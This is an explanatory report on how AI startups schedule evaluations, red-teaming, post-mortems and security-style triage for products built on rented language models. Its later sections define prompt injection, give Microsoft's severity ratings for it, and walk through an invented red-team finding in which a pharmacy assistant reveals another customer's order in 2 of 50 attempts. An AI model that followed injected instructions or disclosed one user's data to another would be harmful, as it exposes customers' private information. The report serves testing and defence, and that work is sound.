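# Weekly safety evaluation and red-teaming at AI startups: routines, reviews and failures

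## Evaluations, red-teaming and post-mortems as recurring work

Companies that sell products built on artificial intelligence (AI) have three main ways of finding out how those products fail. An evaluation is a repeatable test that gives the system set inputs and scores its behavior against stated criteria. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt, by people or programs, to make the system fail or cause harm. A post-mortem is a written review of a failure. AI startups have a particular reason to repeat this work, because they change their products every week and the results of tests run before launch soon go out of date. A company's operating cadence is its fixed schedule of meetings, tests and reviews. The practical problem for a startup is to get safety work onto that schedule and keep it there when everyone is busy shipping.

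### What each one is for

An evaluation, or eval, tests whether a known failure still occurs by checking a system's response to a given input against behavior decided in advance. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, divides an eval into tasks (inputs with success criteria), trials (single attempts at a task) and graders (the code, model or person that scores an attempt). The guide distinguishes the transcript, the full record of a trial including every message and tool use, from the outcome, because a travel assistant can say it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. Language models answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a single pass is weak evidence. Anthropic calculates that a system that succeeds in 75% of trials will pass three in a row only about 42% of the time. Once a system passes an eval reliably,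 the team can move that eval into a regression suite, a set of tests it reruns after each change to find what broke.

Red-teamers look for failures that nobody has yet written a test for. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines the practice as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". A red team adapts to the system it is testing, while an eval repeats the same questions every time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this adaptability as a key advantage over benchmarks. It also warns that finding nothing does not show that the risk is low. The team's make-up and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the system's access to tools all affect what the team finds.

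Some teams automate their attacks, which, according to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), blurs the line between red-teaming and safety benchmarking. If tests are classified by the question they answer, a nightly run of 500 stored attacks is an evaluation, however hostile the prompts, because the team already knows all of them. *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises calling all AI testing red-teaming when red-teaming is one phase of the work. A customer who hears that a startup red-teams weekly could reasonably ask whether the team tried any new attacks last week. Red-teaming is also often episodic, according to *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), so a team may find a weakness in one version and never try the same attack on the next. The paper recommends turning what the attackers learn into tests that the team can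 rerun.

In a post-mortem, a team works out why a particular failure reached users. By then the team can often name the faulty prompt or line of code. They still need to establish which test was missing, who noticed a warning sign but had no way to act on it, and why the repair took a day. In a blameless post-mortem, the reviewers look for the conditions that allowed the mistake rather than for a person to punish. They finish with action items, each a specific change with an owner and a due date. An obvious one is to add an eval that checks for the same failure in future.

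Anthropic recommends running automated evals on each change to the system and each model upgrade, and reading a sample of transcripts weekly. In *AI Evals*, a guide that grew out of their teaching, Husain and Shankar suggest reading 10 to 20 transcripts a week, with a larger review of at least 100 every two to four weeks and another after any incident or jump in complaints. For a new product, they suggest doing the full analysis weekly until the pattern of failures settles. They describe their advice as opinion about what works in most cases.

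### The model and the product

A language model is one part of the product a customer uses. The product also includes the prompt (here, the company's standing instructions to the model), retrieval (software that looks up documents and passes them to the model), tools the model can act through, such as a refund function, and the interface. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) separates model-level evaluation, which measures the capabilities of the model alone, mainly with benchmarks, from product-level evaluation, which covers the whole system in the setting where people use it.

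Most AI startups rent a model from a supplier such as OpenAI or Anthropic instead of training their own. Their software sends text to the supplier and receives text back through an API (application programming interface). The 19 practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed in early 2025 mostly worked this way, and they tested complete systems. This made sense because the supplier usually runs its own tests on the model, which the startup has little power to change. The startup can find and fix mistakes in everything it has built around the model.

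Husain and Shankar give the example of an agent that cancels orders. Its evals might check that it picked the correct order and that it told the customer the order was cancelled only after the cancellation succeeded. A high score on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, is little evidence of either, because the benchmark doesn't involve the company's systems.

Suppliers test whether a model will help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, but *Safe for Whom?* (2025) observes that such evaluations largely examine isolated prompts and responses, without considering the interface, the deployment or the particular user. A model that reliably refuses to explain nerve agents may still give one tenant's phone number to another if the startup's software retrieves both tenants' files. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) traces failures to data,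 surrounding software, output controls and deployment procedures as well as to models, and quotes a practitioner who called them "rarely isolated to the model". *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that even one setting, access to web search, affects a model's output.

Model-level results still help a startup choose a supplier, and a company that trains or fine-tunes its own model needs both kinds of test.

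### How a launch test goes stale

In a single week a startup's prompt can change, and so can the supplier's model, the documents that the system retrieves, the tools it can use and the people who use it. Take an invented company of twelve people that runs a support assistant for online pharmacies. Before launch the team writes 40 test questions with expected answers, and the assistant passes all 40. The following week goes like this:

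- On Monday an engineer adds an instruction to keep replies under 60 words, because customers found them long. The assistant begins to leave out the sentence that sends people with doubts to a pharmacist.
- On Tuesday one pharmacy replaces its children's fever syrup with a brand twice as strong. The old leaflet stays in the document store, and the assistant goes on quoting volumes from it.
- On Wednesday the supplier points the model name that the company uses at a newer version. No line of the company's own code changes.
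- On Thursday the team gives the assistant a tool for changing delivery addresses. None of the 40 questions involves an action.
- On Friday a parents' newsletter recommends the service, and people start asking about infants, late at night and in two languages that the test never covered.

The launch report still shows 40 out of 40. Rerunning the test on Friday evening would catch the missing advice if any of the expected answers includes it, and it might catch a change in the new model. It would do harm on the syrup question, because the expected answer also comes from the old leaflet and the grader would mark a double dose as correct. It would not cover the address tool, which someone at the company ought to attack before a stranger does, or the questions about infants, which the team will find only by reading that week's transcripts. A weekly schedule therefore has to include updating the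 tests as well as rerunning them.

Each of these changes has happened in practice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which a modified prompt reached users of Grok, xAI's assistant on the social network X. Two were blamed on rogue employees and the other on a bad update. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that testing before deployment falls short because data shifts, users adapt to the system and people use it in unplanned ways. It cites Tay, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, as an example.

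A startup may not see its supplier's model change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine offer versioned or dated names, but only five document a name that a customer can pin to one fixed version, and only two publish a central list of which dated version each general name currently refers to. The name deepseek-chat, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A single rater did the scoring, though a co-author then audited the evidence.

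Pinning a dated model version only postpones the change. OpenAI retires models and warns customers that their software may need occasional updates to keep working. In a thread on its developer forum, *Clarification needed*, someone asked whether the general name gpt-5-mini would still work after its dated version was retired, and which model it would then point to. According to the schedule quoted in the thread, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 shuts down on 11 December 2026, and the recommended replacement is GPT-5.5. New features arrive more often than retirements. OpenAI's *Changelog* has entries for 2, 4 and 5 November 2026, covering outbound phone calls, two image models and a model for security work. These change a startup's product only if the startup adopts them, but adopting new features is a large part of what startups do.

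Unannounced model changes seem to be rarer than people suggest. Chauvin and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints (each a single model served by one provider) and tracked the probabilities of the first piece of text returned. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. At that rate, a startup using one endpoint would encounter about 0.86 silent changes a year. However, the providers confirmed no details, and the method works only on endpoints that return these probabilities and cannot be used to tell whether a change would matter to a customer.

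Other evidence for silent changes is weaker. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) saw a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 pass all its tests one day and fail a safe-encoding test the next. They ran 25 prompts by hand through a web page that does not show exact model versions, and they accept that ordinary randomness can look like a change. They also cite Chen, Zaharia and Zou's finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, and say that the version did not change. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the comparison used explicitly different versions. The case for weekly testing therefore rests mostly on the startup's own edits, which it knows about and can tie a test to. Possible changes by the supplier are a good reason to rerun the tests occasionally when nothing seems to have changed.

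*R-BED* (2026) proposes that every piece of test evidence be labelled with the exact configuration it applies to, a review date and an expiry date. The specification has not yet been proven in use, but a team of ten can copy its core by writing the prompt version, model name and date at the top of each test report.

### Quality failures and safety failures

A quality failure is one in which the product does its job badly, as when the pharmacy assistant rambles or misses a discount. A safety failure is one in which somebody comes to harm or could have. An answer can fail on safety without failing on quality. If an assistant politely and accurately reads out another customer's address, a grader that scores helpfulness would give it full marks. An answer can also fail on both, like the doubled dose of syrup, which is a wrong answer to an ordinary question and a danger to a child. Van der Maden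 and colleagues mention a real product where both can happen at once, a system that transcribes clinical conversations, in which one error could reverse a diagnosis.

Most of what companies and consultants publish about their routines concerns quality. Husain and Shankar define evaluation as the systematic measurement of quality, and Anthropic's guide recommends automated evals as the first line of defence against quality problems. These accounts are good evidence that a small team can keep a routine going, and the same tools work for safety, since a team can rerun a test about doses as easily as one about tone. But the accounts don't show that the routine catches dangerous failures, which may be too rare to appear in a small sample. If a team reads 20 randomly chosen transcripts a week, a fault that spoils one conversation in ten will appear in about 88% of weeks. A fault that occurs in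 one conversation in a thousand will appear in about 2% of weeks, and the team has roughly a one in three chance of missing it for a whole year. Choosing odd-looking transcripts, as Husain and Shankar advise, improves the odds only if the dangerous conversations look odd. Some safety failures also occur only when someone attacks the system, and a sample of ordinary customers may not include an attacker, so weekly reading does not replace red-teaming. A high pass rate on a quality suite is likewise weak evidence about harm.

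### Who publishes

Small companies rarely describe their internal reviews publicly. Van der Maden and colleagues note that earlier studies looked at research labs or at Microsoft, and that less is known about startup teams. A startup has little to gain from publishing a list of its own failures, and few people with time to write one. Detailed public accounts therefore tend to come from companies that are no longer startups, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Replit, which sells a coding agent.

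A team of ten or twenty cannot copy their staffing. Anthropic has dedicated teams that own its evaluation infrastructure, while its product teams and domain experts write most of the tasks. A small team can still follow the same steps on a much smaller scale. Anthropic advises beginners to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. At minimum, Husain and Shankar recommend that one person who understands the users spend half an hour reviewing 20 to 50 outputs whenever the product changes significantly.

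## What product teams do in practice, and what competes with it

The interview study by van der Maden and colleagues is one of the most detailed recent accounts of what teams do in practice, as opposed to what evaluation guides recommend they do each week. The researchers spoke to 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. Six worked in organisations of 50 people or fewer, and seven in organisations of more than 500. The researchers did not systematically compare large and small organisations, but they report that a five-person startup and a large enterprise described similar struggles. They recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, which probably favoured people who already cared about evaluation. They also relied on participants' accounts of their work and did not observe it directly.

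### How the teams test

| Practice | People who described it (of 19) | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| User feedback | 17 | Thumbs up or down inside the product, watching people use it |
| Expert evaluation | 15 | Lawyers checking legal answers, specialists trying to break the system |
| Automated tests | 13 | Standard accuracy scores, a language model grading the answers |
| Vibe checks | 12 | Trying the system informally and judging it by feel |
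| Documentation | 6 | Shared definitions of metrics, saved prompts, questions with agreed answers |

These counts don't show how often a team did each thing, or how well. Most people struggled to explain what they did in a vibe check. The designer of a creative-writing assistant, at an organisation of fewer than five people, gave the clearest account. She ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, asked herself whether each reply would sound like a real person if she said it aloud, and recorded marks out of ten in a huge spreadsheet. Her vibe check already had most of the parts of an eval, including repeated inputs and written scores.

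Almost everyone collected feedback from users, but several doubted the value of a thumbs up or down. A researcher working on legal software said an answer can go wrong in several specific ways, and one click doesn't show which. Some teams add a menu of likely complaints. Others watch people use the product, and a researcher on a voice interface for cars described engineers seeing a bug where the user was delighted. Harmful errors that users don't notice are more worrying for safety, because someone who receives a wrong dose in a confident answer has no reason to press thumbs down.

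Thirteen people described automated tests, but none had found a method as reliable as they wanted. Only three used an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output against written criteria. Documentation was the rarest of the five practices, although a team has to write a test down if it wants to repeat it next month. Documentation can take little effort. A researcher at an educational platform with 5 to 50 staff keeps his evaluation prompts in a Google document and updates them as he works out what he likes and dislikes.

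### Results that nobody can act on

Seventeen of the 19 interviewees had met what van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap, in which a team has evaluation results but cannot work out what to change because of them. One interviewee worked on governance at a company of over 500 people that makes case-management software. Her team chose to measure groundedness, the degree to which retrieved documents support a system's answer, partly because her colleagues objected to it less than to other measures. When she asked what they would do about a score of 0.5, the best answer she got was that they would monitor for trends. Nobody answered when she asked whether they would pull the product over bad scores.

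One cause of the gap is that results are often ambiguous. A team of fewer than five people showed its chatbot to a range of users, and a younger Black woman said it seemed patronising. The developers hadn't noticed this and accepted that they needed to address it. But they couldn't tell from her reaction whether to change the tone of the prompt, the chatbot's persona, the length of its replies or the order of the conversation.

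The other cause is that the components of a product interact, so even an exact score may not show which part needs fixing. A wrong answer can come from the prompt, the model, the retrieval settings or a combination of them. A designer of municipal services said that a score of 4.6 out of ten is very hard to improve if you don't know what caused it. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured such effects by giving AI agents 94 tasks drawn from seven companies' real work. The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 64.41 out of 100 inside Anthropic's Claude Code and 53.45 inside OpenAI's Codex, so a team that saw only the lower score could easily have blamed the model.

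An average can also hide the pattern that would point to a cause. Suppose the hypothetical pharmacy assistant scores 0.5 for groundedness on its 40 questions. The leaflets might fully support 20 answers while the assistant invented the other 20, in which case an engineer should check which documents the software retrieved for the invented ones. Or every answer might mix one supported statement with one invented one, which would make the prompt a more likely cause. Reading the failed answers and counting what went wrong in each would show which pattern occurred.

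However, the team can decide when to stop without knowing the cause. Before running the test, it could agree to switch off dosage answers if any of them lacks support in a leaflet, and to keep them off until someone finds out why. The governance researcher's colleagues had no such agreement. Where a bad answer could hurt someone, not having an agreement seems a more urgent problem than the difficulty of diagnosis, and a team of ten can fix it in one meeting.

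Van der Maden and colleagues suggest three strategies for closing the gap, based on the more successful teams in their study and on related research:

- Plan the evaluation along with the product. For each component, the team writes down its most likely failure, how they would detect it and what they could adjust.
- Keep turning informal observations into shared knowledge. Successful teams kept logs that converted vibes into testable hypotheses, met for 30 minutes a week to update their criteria, and asked experts to explain why an output failed instead of only marking it wrong.
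- Change one thing at a time, then measure again before changing anything else. The team records the change, the date, the effect and whether they kept it.

The weekly half-hour is the easiest of these for a startup to adopt because it requires no new software. A team working on healthcare speech software said keeping its evaluation records had saved it weeks. By contrast, the researcher at the educational platform said his team often throws everything out and starts again when it can't isolate a problem.

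Changing one thing at a time has two weaknesses. If a fault arises from a combination of components, changing any one of them may not fix it. A change can also appear to help by chance. One interviewee complained of outputs that work two times in five. A prompt like that passes 8 of 20 trials on average, but it passes 11 or more about one time in eight. A team therefore needs to repeat its trials before it writes "keep" in the log.

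Nobody has tested whether the three strategies work, and such tests are rare in research on the subject. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how practitioners handle fairness, privacy, safety and related concerns. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies, and only two ran controlled experiments.

### The earlier picture from Microsoft

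A lack of resources doesn't explain all of these problems, because teams at Microsoft had many of them too. In *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people there who were adding language models to products, then emailed a survey to 12,878 staff. Of the 332 who responded, only 182 went on to the questions about language models, so the percentages below describe a small group of volunteers.

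Of those who answered, 76.6% reported manual effort in testing and 36.3% agreed that their teams lacked proper evaluation mechanisms. Van der Maden and colleagues appear to misread both figures. They cite the first as the share of effort that teams spend on manual testing, and the second as the share of teams that have proper mechanisms, which is the reverse of what respondents reported.

Even with central tools and specialist staff, only 29.6% had tried running automated evals on a schedule, though nearly all who had found it useful. One engineer described a daily run to track general metrics, and another said her team was looking at how to run responsible-AI tests weekly. Red-teaming was more common, at 48%. One team had moved its red-teaming into the same code as its evals, so running one also ran the other. A startup could copy this by keeping its known attacks in the same file as its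 ordinary test questions.

At Microsoft, every team needs approval from a Deployment Safety Board before it releases a feature that uses a language model, and it has to go back to the board after a significant change such as a move to a new model. One manager said that the testing and sign-off affect the release cycle. A company of twelve has no such board, but it can require approval from a named person who did not write the change.

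A startup may be able to read customer conversations more easily than Microsoft can. Microsoft's rules on customer data often prevent developers from reading the conversations they are trying to improve, so some teams see only a language model's assessment of the conversations. A startup with a handful of customers can ask each one for permission to read transcripts, although some will probably refuse.

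### Whether manual judgement is a stage to outgrow

Researchers agree that teams rely heavily on human judgement but disagree about whether they should try to move away from it. Nahar and colleagues list manual testing as a challenge because it is laborious and inefficient. They say that some teams avoid automation to move quickly and have problems later as a result. Zhou and colleagues, whose study of text-generation systems predates current products, describe practitioners as in an "in-between phase" until better metrics arrive.

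Van der Maden and colleagues argue that in some contexts manual judgement is a necessary adaptation to language models. Public benchmarks give little information about one company's product, and users can reasonably disagree about which of several outputs is good, so a metric often has no correct answer to compare against. A person reading the output can also notice a fault nobody had thought to define. Several of the researchers work in human-computer interaction, which has long used interviews and observation, and they would like their field to help. They acknowledge that their backgrounds shape this interpretation.

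*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) gives some support to their view. It found that manual evaluation was the most common method and was somewhat more common among deployed agents than in the full sample, which included prototypes. If teams needed manual judgement less as their products matured, we would expect it to be less common among deployed agents. But the comparison does not follow any team over time, and deployed products may get more human attention because more is at stake. Teams with deployed agents were also more likely to combine human checks with automated ones.

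In Nahar and colleagues' survey, 65.6% of respondents agreed that evaluations using language models are unreliable. Several Microsoft teams had a model do the initial marking and people review the results. Without any human reviewers, a team would have no way to notice when the model was wrong.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because deciding what counts as a good answer is a different job from checking for it every week. Someone at the pharmacy company has to decide how the assistant should respond to a frightened parent, because no metric can determine that. A program can then check all 40 answers for the sentence about asking a pharmacist, the same way every week. The strategies that van der Maden and colleagues recommend also turn personal impressions into written tests.

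Judging by feel is especially weak for safety because people tend to test the conversations they can imagine. Some interviewees found it hard to imagine what users would ask and tested only the "happy path", in which the user behaves as expected. A team that relies on vibe checks should therefore assign at least one person to test the product as a badly behaved user would.

### Headcount, launch dates and investors

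In a small company, the person who runs the tests usually has other duties. Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies with AI products and found that 19 (70.4%) relied on developers to test as a side task. Seven had no explicit evaluation criteria, and 17 had little confidence that updating the model improved their product. The survey is small and appears in a paper that introduces a benchmark to address this problem, but it suggests that many companies ship model updates without knowing whether they help.

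Extra testers are hard to find. In interviews with van der Maden and colleagues, people said that specialists are expensive to recruit and that coworkers resist evaluation tasks because the work is boring. One felt that new evaluation tools often take more time to learn than they are worth. These constraints favour a short spreadsheet test that a busy engineer will run.

Older research found similar pressures on startups, at a time when more of them trained their own models. *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (Hopkins and Booth, 2021) draws on 17 interviews, 12 of them with people from startups. One pet-care company, with fewer than about 15 employees, retrained its model whenever it collected more videos of dogs, and the model's performance sometimes dropped unpredictably. The company couldn't afford to train several versions and keep the best, as a large company could. It put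 off adding more varied data until users' needs forced it to, which kept the product stable but could also prolong any bias in the model. A startup that rents its model today avoids the cost of training, but each rerun of its tests still takes staff time and incurs API fees.

Several of Hopkins and Booth's interviewees took comfort in the idea that a human would catch the model's mistakes. Hopkins and Booth found this troubling because earlier research shows that people tend to defer to a model's predictions even when they would do better alone. The chief operating officer of a healthcare diagnostics startup called blind spots low risk because a bad outcome meant a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 to $60. Hopkins and Booth note that the patient might disagree. A startup that relies on human review should test whether its reviewers catch planted errors.

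Launch dates compete with testing most directly when results come late. A data scientist at a company of over 500 people told van der Maden and colleagues that when an evaluation finds a problem near the end of development, the response is "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later." He said teams are then stuck with known issues that nobody will ever invest in. Another interviewee said some teams launch without evaluating at all. There is no reason to expect a startup with less money to be more willing to delay a launch, which is a good argument for running a small test early in the week instead of a thorough one the night before release.

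Investors can influence what a company measures as well as how fast it moves. For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage American startups. Many took pride in careful methods but found that outsiders were unimpressed. Two said investors had dismissed presentations of their scientific work as "science projects" or "high school projects". Another said outsiders wanted to see an accuracy of 90% or more, whatever the number measured. If his company's "top 3" accuracy fell short, it could report "top 5" instead. A top-3 score counts a prediction as correct when the right answer is among the system's first three guesses, so allowing five guesses raises the score without improving the product.

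Honest testing could even put a company at a disadvantage. One entrepreneur deliberately included varied data so that his system would work on a wider range of cases, and his results then looked worse than those of competitors with narrower data. Hopkins and Booth also found teams using accuracy figures to appease investors, and warned that this may lead teams to give less priority to varied data. A team that holds weekly reviews should keep the figures it shows investors separate from those it uses to find faults, because using the same figures for both gives everyone a reason to make the test easier.

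Some of the entrepreneurs resisted the pressure by choosing investors who shared their values. Others avoided venture capital because they thought its timelines would undermine sound development. Both studies predate ChatGPT and rely on small samples, so they show that these pressures existed but not how common they are now.

### Demands from customers and the law

A startup that has nothing like Microsoft's board may first face compulsory safety questions from outside the company. If it sells to other businesses, it can expect security questionnaires asking how it stores data, who has access and what it will do after a breach. Some customers also ask for independent evidence, such as a SOC 2 report (an auditor's report on a company's controls) or certification to ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. These requests cover security in general, and a company can satisfy them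 without showing that its assistant gives safe advice. A dated record of evals and red-team findings would be more useful to a customer who asks about the AI itself.

Official approval can matter more to customers than test results. One healthcare entrepreneur told Winecoff and Watkins that his customers responded better to approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, than to statistics. But most of the entrepreneurs who discussed the approval process found it expensive or legally difficult. One company abandoned AI products that the entrepreneur believed could save lives, partly because it struggled with the process. Others looked for loopholes or grey areas that would let them continue without approval. Small companies were not exempt, and one entrepreneur thought the FDA was harder on startups because it did not know them.

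Privacy law was more popular, with most of the entrepreneurs endorsing it and some considering strong privacy a competitive advantage. One company avoided the stricter European rules for a time by choosing where it operated, though the entrepreneur accepted that this could not last. The same rules apply to a weekly transcript review, because transcripts can contain personal data.

The governance researcher told van der Maden and colleagues that some teams already evaluate their products partly to comply with the European Union's AI Act. The Act's duties for high-risk systems depend mainly on what a system is for, so they can apply to a ten-person company that screens job applicants but may not apply to a much larger company with a recipe assistant. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which generally fall on the supplier when a startup rents a model and uses it unchanged.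 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in the *National Law Review* in July 2026, reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

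## The security and reliability routines that AI teams borrow

Security engineers look for flaws that an attacker could exploit, and reliability engineers keep online services running. Both kinds of team agree in advance what they will do about a bad result, which the governance researcher at the case-management company could not get her colleagues to do. Several large companies publish their routines for these teams. The documents are good evidence of what the companies tell their staff to do, but weaker evidence that the staff always manage it.

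### Triage and repair deadlines

In vulnerability triage, a security team decides whether a reported flaw is real, how serious it is and who should fix it. GitLab's *PSIRT Case Lifecycle* describes how this works at GitLab, which sells software development tools (PSIRT means product security incident response team). A customer, an outside researcher or a GitLab employee reports a flaw. Within five days, a security analyst asks for any missing details, opens an issue (an entry in the company's tracking system) and estimates the severity. A security engineer then has ten days to reproduce a serious flaw and identify the affected versions of the product, or twenty days for a less serious one. While the product's engineers write a fix, the security engineer looks for similar flaws elsewhere, then reviews the fix and sends it back if it is inadequate. The product's engineers can also accept the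 risk and leave the flaw unfixed, and the issue remains as a record of who made each decision.

GitLab's *Vulnerability Resolution SLAs* bases repair deadlines on a standard severity score out of ten. Staff have 24 hours to reduce the danger from a critical flaw (9 or above) and 30 days to fix it. They have 30 days for a high-severity flaw, 90 for a medium one and 180 for a low one. GitLab tracks the share of closed flaws that it closed on time and the share of open flaws that are past their deadline. A startup that copies the deadlines needs both figures, because a team that fixed easy flaws promptly and ignored hard ones would have a perfect record on closed flaws.

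A severity score doesn't show how likely an attack is. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, has ordered federal agencies to prioritize flaws by four factors: whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, from December agencies will have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four and must check whether anyone has already used it to break in. At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

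Even this may be too ambitious. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline. CyberScoop also reports Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in that catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. A startup should therefore keep its shortest deadline for very few findings, or its staff will get used to missing it.

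A small team could start from Sourcegraph's *Vulnerability Management Process*, which has only five steps. Every reported flaw becomes an issue, and a member of the security team confirms it within three business days. The owner of the code estimates the work and writes the fix, the security team verifies it, and then the company discloses the flaw. At a company of twelve with no security team, any engineer who did not write the fix can verify it.

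### Microsoft's bug bar

The Security Development Lifecycle is Microsoft's process for including security and privacy work in every phase of software development. Microsoft has required it across the company since 2004. One of its tools is the bug bar, a table written in advance that gives a severity level for each kind of flaw.

One person can look up the severity of a reported flaw in the table. As Microsoft (2010) explained, that person first classifies the flaw by type of threat, such as a denial of service, in which an attacker makes a system unavailable. They then consider who could carry out the attack and how long the effects would last. A flaw that an anonymous visitor can exploit is worse than one that requires an account, and a flaw that locks up a server until somebody physically restarts it is worse than one that interrupts it for a few seconds. The table then gives a level of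 Critical, Important, Moderate or Low, which the person writes in the bug report so that anyone can check it against the table.

With a bug bar, a startup can settle most arguments about severity once, before anyone has a launch to protect. It can start from Microsoft's table, which Microsoft extended to AI systems in 2023 and publishes in its current version. In a prompt injection, an attacker gets instructions into the text that a model reads. Microsoft rates this flaw Critical if the attacker can obtain another user's data, or act on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything, and Important if the user has to click on something first. Microsoft doesn't count getting an assistant to reveal its own standing instructions as a vulnerability, which could save a small team from spending a week on an embarrassing but harmless finding.

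### The weekly review and the on-call engineer

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, reviews its operations in a two-hour meeting every week. According to AWS's *The Wheel*, senior leaders, the general managers of all the services and many engineers attend. Each service has a dashboard of measurements showing how well it is running. The meeting is usually divided into fifteen-minute slots. Some cover particular incidents, but for most of them the organisers spin a software wheel of fortune to pick a team, which has to explain its dashboard and answer questions. AWS had more than a hundred services, too many to hear from in one meeting, and it used a wheel instead of a roster so that every team would be ready every week.

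The people at the meeting decide what to do about anything unusual. AWS's *Hold operational review meetings for data transparency* requires presenters to explain what caused a notable change and what they have done or will do about it. GitLab holds a similar weekly review for its engineering managers and keeps the agenda in a shared document, according to its *Operational Excellence*. That document can also serve as the record.

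One benefit of reviewing operations metrics together is that teams hear about each other's mistakes. AWS's *Perform operations metrics reviews* gives the example of a team that replaces an outdated software library after it causes a long outage, while other teams using the same library never learn that they are at risk. The same could easily happen at an AI startup, where an engineer might find that a new model ignores one of her instructions and rewrite her prompt without telling the colleague whose prompt contains the same line. A company of twelve can cover all its features in half an hour, but it could still pick one at random and ask that feature's owner to explain last week's failures in detail.

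A weekly meeting is too slow if an assistant starts giving out home addresses on a Saturday night. Reliability teams use an on-call rotation, in which engineers take turns being available for urgent problems. When an alert or complaint comes in, the engineer on duty, sometimes with a backup, decides whether to fix the problem, switch something off or wake somebody else. They should write down what they saw and did, with times, for the post-mortem.

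Google's *Being On-Call* limits on-call duty to 25% of a reliability engineer's time, and its *On-Call* sets a target of at most two incidents per shift. With two people always on duty, the 25% limit requires at least eight engineers, which is also the minimum attributed to Google's book in an article from the computing association USENIX. A startup with one person on duty needs four, which may be most of its engineers. It also has to decide what triggers an alert. A crashed server is easy to detect automatically, but a harmful answer reaches the user as an ordinary successful reply. The startup therefore needs an urgent route for complaints and, where possible, automatic checks for specific failures.

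### One AI finding, from report to retest

Suppose the invented pharmacy company tests whether its assistant keeps customers' orders separate. A tester creates two accounts, signs in as customer A and asks 50 times, in different words, about an order belonging to customer B. In two of the 50 attempts, the assistant reveals the details of B's order. The issue might look like this:

| Entry | What the team writes |
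|---|---|
| Finding | Signed in as A, the tester got B's medicine and address in 2 of 50 attempts. Links to all 50 transcripts, with the prompt version and model name. |
| Severity | Critical |
| Owner | The engineer who wrote the order-lookup tool |
| Interim measure | Order lookup off from 3 p.m. today. The assistant sends customers to their account page instead. |
| Deadline | Permanent fix within seven days. Lookup stays off until the retest passes. |
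| Retest | A colleague repeats the 50 attempts and tries new ones, including through the address-change tool. |

"Critical" is a reasonable rating even though the assistant behaved correctly 48 times, because a customer can ask as often as they like. If each attempt has a 4% chance of working, a person who makes 50 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Microsoft's table also supports the higher rating, because the attacker obtains another customer's data without that customer doing anything. For online services in general, Microsoft bases severity on how sensitive the exposed data is, so a shoe shop might reasonably choose "Important" for the same fault, since a customer's shoe size is less sensitive than a list of their medicines. If the team later lowers the rating, it should follow GitLab's *Security Incident Severity and Priority Matrix* and write down why.

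Switching off the lookup meets GitLab's 24-hour limit for mitigating a critical flaw. While it is off, the team should search past transcripts for cases in which real customers received someone else's details, much as CISA requires agencies to check for break-ins. If it finds any, it needs legal advice as well as engineering help.

Changing the lookup tool to return only the signed-in customer's orders would be a better repair than adding a line to the prompt telling the assistant never to discuss other people's orders. The prompt line would be the quickest repair and might reduce the rate, but the model would still receive B's details and could repeat them. After changing the tool, an engineer can check with an ordinary software test that it rejects every other request. The colleague should still repeat the conversations, in case B's details reach the model by another route. Fifty clean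 attempts alone would prove little, because the original fault would produce that result about one time in eight.

### Where the security analogy fails

Ownership, deadlines and retesting work as well for this finding as for any other security flaw, partly because the team could move the decision out of the model and into ordinary code. That often isn't possible. Suppose the assistant gives an adult dose in 2 of 50 conversations where a parent has said the patient is a child. The team rewrites the prompt, and after many more trials the rate appears to have fallen to 1 in 200. An engineer can usually close a conventional security issue once a colleague has verified the fix, but here the dangerous behaviour still occurs, only less often.

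GitLab sets repair deadlines only for flaws that its staff can fix, so its policy does not settle this case. Security teams have a partial equivalent in mitigation, which reduces a danger without removing its cause. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use, does not require a full repair once a provider has restricted a flaw so that attackers can no longer reach it over the internet or automate an attack. The pharmacy company could similarly stop the assistant from answering any question about a child's dose and refer parents to a pharmacist. If it keeps the feature, it should mark the issue "reduced" instead of "closed" and record the measured rate, the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk and the date of the next test.

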